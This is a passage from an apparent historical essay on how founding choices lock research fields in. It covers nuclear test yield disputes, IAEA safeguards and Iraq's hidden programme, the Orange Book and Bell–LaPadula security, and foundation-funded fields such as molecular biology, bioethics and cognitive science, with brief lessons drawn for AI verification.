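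The dispute also delayed the evidence that could have settled it. Under the 1974 treaty, each side would give the other the true yields of some of its tests once both had ratified. Some senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields accurately enough, but without ratification the Soviet Union did not have to provide the data that would have improved the measurements. The exchange did not take place until 1988. The US government also kept the constants in its formula secret, so outside seismologists couldn't check the calculation directly.

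The Reagan administration preferred a different technique called CORRTEX, which measures how fast the shock wave from an explosion crushes a cable in a nearby hole. It has to be set up in advance at a known site, so it cannot detect a secret test. A former Pentagon official said that some colleagues saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete ban. In 1988, Soviet scientists watched CORRTEX being used in Nevada, where it gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for an American test, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismographs had correctly measured the test at 140 kilotons.

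Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban, so he and van der Vink were not neutral. But the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods. Lynn Sykes, a Columbia seismologist who testified at several hearings in the 1980s, remembers much the same opposition. He describes in Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* "exceedingly conservative people", particularly at the defence research agency that had paid for Vela.

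This dispute passes the three-part test for lock-in more clearly than the first-motion method does. The alternative was a full correction, which explosions outside Nevada had supported since the 1960s. The barriers were military caution, secrecy and opposition to a test ban. However, the estimate that persisted was an official one, and officials kept it even as the field changed its view. Seismologists, including some funded by the government, produced most of the evidence against it.

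### Measuring declared nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to accept the agency's safeguards. The main method is *material accountancy*, which works much like an audit of a warehouse. A plant divides its site into areas and keeps a record of the nuclear material entering and leaving each one. Inspectors check the records and measure a sample of the material themselves. For each area and period they calculate:

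Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000, ships 990 and finishes with 205 has five kilograms unaccounted for. That might be theft, but some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, and every measurement has an error. If the calculation has a standard error of 10 kilograms, a gap of five is little evidence of theft. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it were about 33 kilograms or more. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb possible. Inspectors therefore depend on accurate instruments, and also use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits.

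Many of those instruments came from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, where the physicist Bob Keepin started a safeguards programme in 1966 after two years at the IAEA. Inspectors had been sending samples away for chemical analysis, and Keepin wanted instruments that could measure the material on the spot by detecting its radiation. *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program* (Summerscales, 2026), a history in the laboratory's own magazine, describes one of the first, the SAM-II of 1971. This battery-powered detector, the size of a briefcase, could locate nuclear material and measure uranium enrichment. With an added neutron counter, it could also measure plutonium. The IAEA used it as standard equipment for many years.

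Inspectors needed training to use such equipment, and Los Alamos began its first formal course in 1973. Since 1980, every new IAEA inspector has had to take a two-week course there within the first year of the job. The programme has trained about 7,000 people, including more than 1,000 IAEA inspectors. Some of its teachers developed the equipment they teach people to use. The laboratory also wrote the standard manual, first published in 1991, with a second edition in 2024. It recruits some of its staff from the courses. Massimo Aparo, who took the inspectors' course in 1985, later became head of safeguards at the IAEA.

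Los Alamos designs safeguards instruments, teaches inspectors to use them and writes the textbook, so few founding groups can have had more control over how newcomers learn a field. On the evidence available, its methods have probably lasted because they work. Its control over training doesn't prove that it locked the field into those methods, and nobody has shown that a neglected method would measure declared plutonium or uranium better. Inspectors who bring problems back from the field also give the laboratory a reason to improve its instruments. Summerscales reports that the course director wants to add a more portable detector that interests the IAEA.

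More seriously, a field built around measurement may have led the IAEA to look in the wrong place. Material accountancy can show that declared material is still where a government says it is, but it can't find material that was never declared. Recomputation has the same limit in AI verification because it checks only the work that the operator has declared.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards. IAEA inspectors checked its declared nuclear material twice a year at Tuwaitha, a large research centre near Baghdad. In November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, they found all of the declared material in place.

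After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider powers to search the country. In June, inspectors followed a convoy of lorries and photographed large pieces of equipment for enriching uranium with magnets, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July the government admitted to a programme it had hidden for years. Its engineers had done some of the early work at Tuwaitha, in buildings a short distance from those the inspectors visited. Iraq had also spent heavily on undeclared enrichment plants elsewhere.

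The inspectors had measured accurately but had checked the wrong things, or at least too few. In 1992 the agency's governing board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites, a power the agency already had on paper but had not used in this way. The agency also began a programme to find undeclared activity. One new method was to wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the dust for tiny particles, which can reveal that someone has enriched uranium or separated plutonium nearby.

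In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each country can choose to accept. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on making nuclear fuel and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often 24 hours, and take samples of dust, soil or water there. The purpose of inspections changed from checking a government's accounts to judging whether those accounts were complete.

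### Whether researchers or states drew the boundary

The rival explanation is that governments, not the researchers who built the instruments, confined inspectors to declared sites. The order of events supports this, since governments negotiated the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971, before Los Alamos taught its first course. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants or learn commercial secrets. They also saw the rules as unfair, because the United States and other nuclear powers would not face the same compulsory inspections. The agreement therefore limited routine inspections to "strategic points" in declared plants. The 1980 training rule prepared inspectors for a job that governments had already defined.

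Researchers helped make that definition workable. At Karlsruhe in West Germany, a group under the physicist Wolf Häfele had studied how inspectors could follow the flow of nuclear material by measuring it at a few well-chosen places. The preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed this kind of research. Governments that wanted limited inspections could therefore argue on technical grounds that such inspections would be enough. The researchers didn't impose the limit, but governments might have found it harder to defend without the Karlsruhe method.

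The agency also changed quickly after 1991, which counts against the idea that researchers had held it back. It tested dust sampling within two or three years of the Iraqi discoveries and was using it routinely by 1996. If inspectors had stayed at declared sites mainly because of their instruments and training, they would probably have taken longer to learn anything else. Much of the necessary expertise already existed in the weapons states, which had analysed radioactive particles for decades to learn about each other's programmes.

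Old measuring skills were also useful for the new question. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion, but the agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two further sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had a suitable method and good evidence, but they couldn't enter the sites without the government's consent.

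Training may still have had some effect. A course in measuring declared material does not teach people to search for hidden plants, and an agency staffed by its graduates might be slower to notice what it is missing. The agency may also have chosen staff who liked exact measurement. Nobody has compared inspectors with different training, so the size of the training effect is unknown, but it was probably much smaller than the effect of the governments' rules.

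The three-part test gives a fairly clear result for safeguards as a whole. The neglected alternative was searching for undeclared activity, and the barrier was that governments didn't want inspectors moving freely around their territory. Long before 1991, there was also a sign that the alternative was worth pursuing. In 1981 Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector responsible for the region that included Iraq, resigned and warned the US Senate that safeguards could not be relied on to detect secret plutonium production at an Iraqi reactor. Israel had just bombed the reactor, and many governments were more concerned with defending the inspection system than expanding it.

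The narrow inspections therefore seem to have persisted because of lock-in, caused mainly by governments. It is less clear that this was an avoidable mistake. In 1970, countries such as West Germany and Japan might have refused a treaty with inspections as broad as those of the Additional Protocol, so a narrow system that most countries accepted may have been the better choice. The case for broader inspections was stronger by the 1980s, but enough governments agreed to them only after a scandal in Iraq.

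## Computer security and the US military's first definition of the problem

A small group of specialists in American computer security had more freedom to define their subject than nuclear inspectors, who worked within limits that governments had negotiated. The specialists built their subject around a problem that mattered mostly to the armed forces.

The Defense Department used to keep its computers in locked vaults and run users' jobs one after another. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, so one person's program could be in memory alongside another person's secret data. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but had occasional secret missions, and it wanted staff without security clearance to use the computers that handled them. An Air Force centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers cleared for Secret to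 work on a machine holding Top Secret data. Specialists called this need *multilevel security*.

### How two panels narrowed the question

In October 1967 the Defense Department formed a task force under Willis Ware of RAND, with members from the intelligence agencies, contractors and universities. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report, concluded that existing technology could protect a machine if every user had clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but not if uncleared people connected over unprotected lines. The task force also warned that software safeguards were not enough without physical, personnel and administrative ones. The task force classified the report, although it thought the contents were available in any well-stocked technical library. In a foreword to the 1979 reissue, Ware wrote that industry at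 large and civil agencies had generally had no access to the original.

MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, quote Roger Schell, an Air Force major, complaining that Ware's panel offered "almost nothing by way of solutions". In 1972 Schell commissioned a second panel, run by the consultant James Anderson. Five of its ten members had served on Ware's task force or helped it. Schell, Downey and Popek say their office's working notes influenced Anderson's study that year, along with two attempts to model security mathematically. One of those attempts was at Case Western Reserve University, where the chairman of Anderson's panel was a professor. The field's advisers and its first theorists therefore belonged to much the same circle.

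*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) concentrated on the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and writes programs to take over the machine. Every known "tiger team", a group assigned to break into a system, had succeeded. Repairing one large system had recently taken more than 250 changes and 10 to 15 person-years. The panel estimated that an attacker could still find and exploit a new hole in a repaired system for about $8,000. It concluded that patching was futile for multilevel security and that designers had to build protection in from the start.

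The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor should be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse completely. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too big. The software part of a reference monitor is called a *security kernel*. The research organisation MITRE later built a demonstration kernel with only about 1,000 instructions.

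Anderson's panel asked for $8 million over six years to develop a prototype. It estimated that existing arrangements, such as separate machines and extra clearances, cost about $100 million a year. It expected the government to write a specification and suppliers to build to it. Steven Lipner, who had been on the panel, finds the plan "surprisingly silent" about a computer industry that sold to many other customers (*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, 2015).

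### Two rules for keeping secrets

At MITRE, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out what a secure computer should allow. Their model gives every user, program and file a secrecy level and applies two main rules. The first, "no read up", stops a program from reading a file above its user's clearance. The second, "no write down", stops a program from writing to a file with a lower level than one it has open for reading.

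Suppose a planner with Secret clearance runs a program to tidy up a secret flight plan. The rules give these results:

| File | Level | Can the program read it? | Can it write to it while reading the flight plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen menu | Unclassified | Yes | No |
| Crew list | Confidential | Yes | No |
| Flight plan | Secret | Yes | Yes |
| War plan | Top Secret | No | Yes |

The second rule is needed because the program might contain a Trojan horse, hidden instructions that do something its user doesn't know about. The rule would stop the program from copying the flight plan into the canteen menu, where anybody could read it. The first rule would not prevent this, because the planner is allowed to see the flight plan.

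Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system that starts in a secure state and follows the rules at every change stays secure. Designers could therefore check each kind of change once instead of imagining every possible attack. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel that followed such a model was "penetration-proof".

Real machines needed exceptions to the rule against writing information to a lower classification. A program that manages printing has to read Top Secret documents and also send unclassified ones to the printer, so designers had to let it break the rule and trust it not to leak secrets. Programs could also leak secrets without writing anything. While a program reads an unclassified file, the system stops other programs from changing it. A Trojan horse with access to secrets can open and close the file in a pattern, and an accomplice can decode the pattern by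 trying to write to the file and noting when the system refuses. Engineers found they could slow these *covert channels* but not remove them all.

MacKenzie and Pottinger also describe a sharper objection, made in 1985 by John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory. He claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem held for an absurd system that answers any request by lowering everything to the lowest secrecy level. People still dispute whether this refutes the model, but it suggests that the proof could guarantee little if the definition of security was wrong.

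### A ladder with proof at the top

Schell's main project was a kernel for Multics, an operating system that MIT had developed and Honeywell sold. The Air Force never fully funded the project, and it collapsed in 1976. Stephen Walker, who moved from the military research agency ARPA to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, continued the military's work on computer security with a new strategy, in which the government would set criteria and grade the products that companies chose to submit. The National Security Agency (NSA) opened a centre to do this in 1981, with Schell as deputy director. In 1983 the centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover.

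The table gives each class's main requirement and its number of evaluations from 1984 to 1998, summed from Lipner's yearly figures. Several products were evaluated more than once.

| Class | Main demand | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection | – |
| C1 | Users can control who sees their files | 1 |
| C2 | Also tighter access control and a record of activity | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
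| B2 | Also a formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | Also a convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Also formal proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

Even A1 required proof only of the design, which left open whether the finished program followed it. Two experts in automated proof, Robert Boyer and J Moore, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that the aim was to find flaws, and that proving the code was pointless if the specification was wrong. He added that by the time anyone had proved a whole product correct, the company would be selling a later version.

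Formally verifying the code was hardly feasible anyway. In one early project, highly trained specialists verified two to six lines a day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed about 7 to 20 years to verify the 10,000-line kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1.

### What the definition left at the margin

Bell and LaPadula's two rules protect secrets but do little to keep data correct. In the example, the rules don't stop the planner's program from adding false figures to the Top Secret war plan. Specialists call protection against improper changes *integrity*. MITRE had modelled it in the 1970s, but it never received as much attention as secrecy.

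In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses cared mainly about the integrity of their data, and worried more about fraud and error than about someone reading their accounts. Accountants had long relied on two safeguards that secrecy labels cannot express. Clark and Wilson called the first the *well-formed transaction*, meaning that staff can change records only through approved procedures that keep the books consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. The second was *separation of duty*. If one person orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third approves the payment, no one can steal by inventing a delivery unless several people conspire. To enforce these rules, a computer has to control which programs may change which data and which people may run them.

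That October, the NSA's own evaluation centre co-sponsored a workshop in response to the criticism, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Two weeks later, Ware (1987) considered whether defence and commercial aims could be reconciled in *Computer Security Policy Issues*. By then, though, the Orange Book had been in use for four years. In a survey of formal security models, Carl Landwehr attributed the field's early emphasis to the need for security having been more apparent in military than in commercial computing.

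Networks were a more surprising omission, because the first customers had asked for them. All ten Air Force commands that described their needs to Anderson's panel listed networks. The panel recognised that one hostile machine could compromise all the others, but it knew too little about the problem and left it to exploratory research. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that the Orange Book's seven classes were explicitly for standalone computers. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT still covered only machines that were off the network and had their floppy drives disabled.

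The founders also gave little weight to finding and fixing ordinary software flaws. They were right that a failed break-in doesn't prove a system secure, but in the late 1990s a new industry of vulnerability hunters showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. Finding and patching flaws, which Anderson's panel had thought futile for its purpose, became routine. Lipner himself later led Microsoft's programme for building security work into ordinary software development.

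### Why companies stopped climbing

The NSA centre expected companies to start at C2, add secrecy labels to reach B1, and then move up to the higher classes. Its staff called B1 "training wheels", but most companies never got past it.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Building and evaluating a very secure product took years, so it was expensive and out of date by the time it reached the market. Government buyers asked for high security and then waived the requirement, and low sales raised the price further. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP. The Digital Equipment Corporation began planning an A1 system in 1981 and was still testing it in late 1989, by which time many customers had moved from time-sharing to workstations. To save time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet, a standard way of connecting computers. Export controls would also have made the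 system hard to sell abroad. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it in 1990. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers, so his account of weak demand is partly a defence of his own decision, but the evaluation figures support it.

The evaluations also frustrated companies that sought lower ratings. The Orange Book's drafters had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary that the evaluators had to interpret for themselves. Companies and evaluators argued over questions such as whether the rules covered the operators in the machine room. Evaluators began to demand design documents even for the C2 and B1 ratings, and companies hired people to write them solely for the evaluators.

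Secrecy labels had less appeal than the founders expected, even in the armed forces. The Naval Research Laboratory tested the Bell–LaPadula rules on military email and found the system almost unusable. Commercial customers did not want the labels at all. From 1987 the government required C2 for computers that handled national security information, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations then increased markedly at both C2 and B1, although repeat evaluations of the same products exaggerate the rise at B1. Companies started no new systems aimed at B2 or above.

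European countries had meanwhile set up their own schemes, so companies had to pay for two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced the American and European schemes. In 2014 its American branch announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify the cost.

Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, chiefly because it drew researchers into "blind alleys" such as formal models of secrecy labels. MacKenzie and Pottinger put more weight on changes in computing, since the move to networks had replaced the problem the models described with a different one. The two explanations are compatible, because a system designed for time-sharing was bound to sell badly once customers no longer wanted it.

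### Locked in, then dropped

There is a good case that lock-in occurred within the government. Schell and several colleagues from MITRE carried their ideas from the cancelled Multics project into the new criteria. In 1982 their example of a B3 system was the version of Multics that the project would have produced. The centre also made developers convert their proof software to run on Multics, on which Schell had done his doctoral research, just as other users were moving to machines of their own. Walker complained that the conversions "burned up everybody's energy".

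Integrity and network security were neglected alternatives, despite early signs that both were worth pursuing. The Orange Book created a barrier by tying confidence in a product to particular features. A simple product without secrecy labels could not earn a high grade, however thoroughly its makers had proved it correct. British and other European officials considered this a serious flaw and graded features and confidence separately. The Common Criteria largely followed their approach.

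Outside the government, the barrier was much weaker. Companies could sell ungraded products, and academics could publish other models, as Clark and Wilson did. The agenda lost influence mainly because companies lost money on it, which is the kind of correction that Liebowitz and Margolis expect from markets. Their argument depends on paying customers, which AI hardware verification largely lacks in 2026. Computer security had such customers, and the correction still took more than a decade after the Air Force stopped funding the original project.

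The field's founding question, how people with different clearances can share a computer, now matters only in a few specialised military systems, but the methods developed to answer it are used more widely. Most operating systems now have the access controls that C2 required. Rules that users can't override are also used for purposes unrelated to clearances. Android phones, for example, use SELinux, a set of such controls that began at the NSA, to stop a compromised app or service from taking over the rest of the phone.

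Formal proof also returned. In 1997 MacKenzie and Pottinger saw little prospect of commercial demand for it in security products. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes formal methods as having a renaissance "after spending decades in the shadows", and the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* lists several military research programmes that use them, including one to make them accessible to ordinary engineers. The Orange Book had required proof long before the tools were ready, and companies had sensible reasons for giving it up.

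## Fields seeded by foundations: molecular biology, bioethics and cognitive science

The US armed forces paid for computer security research because they needed secure computers, whereas private foundations have sometimes funded a field simply because they thought it should exist. Several of those fields are now old enough to compare with the foundations' original plans.

Luke Muehlhauser examined several such fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He was working for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted lessons for its grants on risks from advanced AI. He started with his colleagues' earlier research on the history of philanthropy, including a list of foundations' success stories, and with the cases in *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*. He then picked fields that resembled AI risk research as it was in mid-2016 and had useful published histories.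 He read about bioethics fairly thoroughly and about seven other fields more quickly.

Muehlhauser's main finding was that funders can often enlarge a field by obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. American geriatrics, the medicine of old age, is a typical example. In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation dropped most of its other work to build up the field, and by 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Its grantees also persuaded licensing bodies to put geriatrics questions in their exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. Some of the grants disappointed, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them.

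Muehlhauser's sample can't show how often foundations' efforts to build fields work. He drew his candidates partly from lists of successes and needed published histories, so fields that had faded were unlikely to be picked, though he did include two that hardly grew. "Working" here also means only that a field got bigger, and a field can grow quickly around a poor agenda.

One of Muehlhauser's cases, the American conservative legal movement, is useful because its funders changed their minds. He relies on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles. Early donors set up conservative law firms region by region, which tied the firms to local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when a state policy favoured their companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation criticising almost everything the movement had built. Over the following years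 the foundations moved their money to organisations that did what Horowitz recommended, and the new law firms, unlike the old ones, won important Supreme Court cases. Teles found that the older organisations changed much later, if at all.

This was an advocacy movement, so it is only a partial guide to research. But Myers found that redirecting established scientists is expensive, and Teles's account suggests that a funder who wants a different agenda may do better to pay for new groups. It also helped that a few foundations provided much of the money, since they could all read the same report. A field with few funders can change direction quickly if those funders decide they were wrong.

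### Molecular biology

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, joined the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 and soon took charge of its spending on natural science. He wanted biologists to use the much better tools of physics and chemistry. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, his staff looked for researchers who already worked across disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems. Weaver called the programme "vital essences", then "experimental biology", and in 1938 "molecular biology". It ran until 1951 and supported Linus Pauling, who was studying chemical bonds, and the geneticists George Beadle and Edward Tatum, who were finding out how genes control metabolism. It also paid for research on subjects ranging from vitamins to photosynthesis.

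The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* says that the foundation established the new science "almost singlehandedly". The Roundtable, an association of donors, also publishes the almanac from which Muehlhauser took some of his cases. Historians disagree about how far the foundation steered the field. In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), Lily Kay argues that foundation officers and leading scientists deliberately directed molecular biology towards a shared vision, which included a "science of man" that might help to control human behaviour.

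Pnina Abir-Am had already challenged the foundation's importance in 1982, in a dispute recounted by García Deister (2011) in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular revisada*. Abir-Am accepted that Weaver's grants sped up the study of life at the molecular level by moving techniques from physics into biology, which she called a "colonisation". But molecular biology became a discipline only in the 1960s, after the war had made governments the main funders, so she considered the foundation's contribution to the discipline more apparent than real.

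Four historians replied. Edward Yoxen thought that the foundation had chosen problems, experimental systems and methods, and had tried to change what biologists accepted as an explanation. John Fuerst argued that physics had supplied some of the field's questions as well as its tools. Robert Kohler later took a different view from both. He thought Weaver cared less about particular problems than about backing people who worked across disciplines.

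Kohler's reading best fits the variety of the grants. A funder with a narrow list of questions would probably not have paid for research on both chemical bonds and photosynthesis. If Kohler is right, Weaver mainly influenced which methods biologists used and who got to use them, and left the questions fairly open.

In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod of the Pasteur Institute in Paris proposed the operon, a group of genes that a bacterium switches on together, for instance when there is milk sugar to digest. Historians often present it as the answer to a fundamental problem that molecular biologists had been trying to solve from the start. García Deister thinks this assumption supports the story of a far-sighted foundation, because it makes the foundation appear to have chosen the right problems in the 1930s. Abir-Am also noted that prize-winners and official advisers increasingly tell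 the story of how molecular biology began. A field's histories may exaggerate its founders' influence partly because successful members write them.

Weaver himself planned the foundation's exit from molecular biology. In the early 1950s he moved much of the money to agriculture, and molecular biology kept growing because government and industry were starting to pay for it on a larger scale. The worldwide seismograph network, by contrast, nearly collapsed when its military funder left.

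#### Seven viruses and a summer course

One group of early molecular biologists tied its members to particular materials much more tightly than Weaver did. Max Delbrück, a German physicist, went to the California Institute of Technology on a Rockefeller fellowship, intending to work on fruit flies. According to *Deep Reads*, he learned of the promise of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, in a chance conversation there.

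In 1944 phage researchers were using whatever viruses they had, which made it hard to compare results between laboratories. That year Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, numbered T1 to T7, and to grow them on a single strain of bacterium under standard conditions. *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages* counts this among the most important advances in the history of phage research because it made such comparisons possible.

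In the summer of 1945 Delbrück began teaching a short course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. The course continued for about 25 years, and newcomers, many of them physicists, learned the group's techniques on the viruses it used. Seymour Benzer took the course in 1948 and later mapped the fine structure of phage genes.

The agreement left open which of the seven viruses researchers would use. T1 got the least attention, probably because, as *The TolC and Lipopolysaccharide-Specific Escherichia coli Bacteriophage TLS* explains, it survives drying and tends to destroy laboratories' bacterial cultures. Most early studies used T2. *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* attributes the later move to T4 largely to Benzer's project in the mid-1950s and to another in which Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar built up a large collection of T4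 mutants and gave them freely to other laboratories. Here a shared tool drew researchers to a particular subject, as the chemical probes did for nuclear receptors.

The agreement also had a drawback. All seven phages kill their hosts quickly, but some other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium for many generations. Delbrück long doubted this, and experiments on the seven could not have proved him wrong. In 1950 André Lwoff, working in Paris on a different bacterium, convincingly demonstrated dormancy. Research on dormant phages then helped Jacob and Monod work out the operon, and they shared a Nobel Prize with Lwoff in 1965.

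Dormant phages were a neglected alternative well worth pursuing, but a standard list of phages and Delbrück's disbelief had kept them out. This only affected people who followed Delbrück, and Lwoff did not need his permission. Other groups were independent too. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape*, a scientist's personal account, credits the revolution in biology to Delbrück's group and to chemists led by Arthur Kornberg, and reports that the two hardly exchanged information. Standard test problems would likewise help AI verification groups compare their results, but the field would also need a few people who ignored them.

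### Bioethics

For most of the twentieth century, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but they did little with that authority. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its principles according to conscience. New treatments such as heart transplants then raised ethical questions, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Doctors mostly did not want to spend time on these questions, and theologians, philosophers and lawyers began to work on them instead.

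Foundations funded institutes where these people could work. Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and others, and its journal soon became the leading one in the field. The Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35 million to set up the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University in 1971, and within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks they did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" with how much came of it.

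The first bioethicists were lucky in their timing. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required an ethics course, and 15 offered no ethics teaching at all. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools had a required course. Doctors had not written a textbook because there had been no market for one, so instructors used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress of the Kennedy Institute. It organises medical ethics around four principles: respecting a patient's choices, avoiding harm, doing good and treating people fairly. The historian Robert Baker, quoted by Muehlhauser, argues that generations of medical students and the founding members of hospital ethics committees learned to think in those terms.

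Baker supports this by comparing America with Europe, where doctors faced the same new treatments but had kept control of medical ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the rules for euthanasia with the legal authorities and gave bioethicists no major role. Baker concludes that bioethicists became powerful in America because organised medicine there had not kept control of medical ethics. This is one historian's explanation, and America and Europe differ in many other ways, but it would also explain why so little money had such a large effect.

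What the founders of bioethics taught has lasted better than their opinions. Early bioethicists tended to be more religious than doctors, more attached to fixed duties and more cautious about new medical technology. Muehlhauser says that the field is probably more diverse now and that many of its members are openly utilitarian, judging actions by their consequences. Some of the challenges to the founders' approach came from insiders. Albert Jonsen, who had helped write one of the field's founding documents, argued with Stephen Toulmin in 1988 for reasoning from particular cases instead of general principles. In 1990 Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked what they called "principlism", complaining that the four principles work as a checklist and give no guidance when they conflict. But medical students still learn the four principles, and the laws and court decisions that the first bioethicists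 influenced still have an outsized effect.

It is hard to say whether this is lock-in. Reasoning from cases is a plausible neglected alternative, and it faced a barrier because a school that suddenly needed a course would use the book that was available. But there is no agreed way to test whether students taught from cases make better decisions, so there is no good evidence that the alternative would have been better. Muehlhauser notes that people still dispute whether the takeover of medical ethics was a good thing.

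The order of events may be more useful to people starting other fields. The book came out while schools were making the subject compulsory, and its terms became the standard vocabulary without having to displace a rival. If governments suddenly needed thousands of people trained to inspect data centres, they would probably use whatever manual already existed, including its untested guesses.

### Cognitive science

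Cognitive science began as an attempt to combine several disciplines in the study of the mind. *Cognitive science*, an overview of the subject, lists a "substantial infusion of funds" from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation among the things that gave the field an institutional presence. In 1978 George Miller and others wrote a report on the field for the foundation. They wrote that researchers shared the aim of finding out how the mind represents and processes information, and how the brain does it. A diagram in the report linked psychology, linguistics, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology.

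Psychology did not dominate cognitive science at first. The core disciplines were AI, psychology and linguistics. Two AI researchers and two psychologists who leaned towards AI founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977, according to Gentner's *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (2019).

In *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019), Rafael Núñez and colleagues used four indicators to assess whether the plan had worked. Bender (2019) describes these indicators in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*.

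| Indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Authors' affiliations in *Cognitive Science*, 1,020 articles since 2000 | Psychology heavily over-represented, anthropology almost absent |
| Citations to and from the journal in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | Mostly linked to psychology |
| Subjects in which cognitive science faculty took their doctorates | Many psychologists, no anthropologists, and a mix that varied widely between departments |
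| Cognitive science curricula | No consistent curriculum, and no required course in anthropology |

Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had failed to turn from a collection of disciplines into a coherent one. The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published a set of replies, most of which accepted the data on psychology but rejected the conclusion.

Gentner's main objection was that the founders had never wanted a single theory. When she asked two of them, Donald Norman replied that he had certainly not expected one coherent view of cognition. Allan Collins said he hadn't thought about the question and had just wanted a journal about how AI, psychology and computational linguistics might inform each other. These are memories from forty years later, and Gentner had sent both men the critical article with her question, which may have put them on the defensive. Still, the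 1978 report partly supports them, since people can share an objective without sharing a theory.

Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, criticised the citation analysis by Núñez and colleagues because it sorted journals into the branches of a tree and allowed each journal only one branch. A journal that draws on six disciplines must then be grouped with just one, and that one is psychology because many of the journal's authors trained in psychology and cite psychologists. Even so, the main cognitive science journals formed a tighter cluster over time and moved further from traditional cognitive psychology. Schunn also thought it healthy for departments to differ, because if all of them relied on neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would damage them all.

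McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, argued that the four indicators did not suit cognitive science, which they said was thriving in both research and teaching. Even if they are right, the field could still have lost the balance its founders intended.

#### How psychology took over

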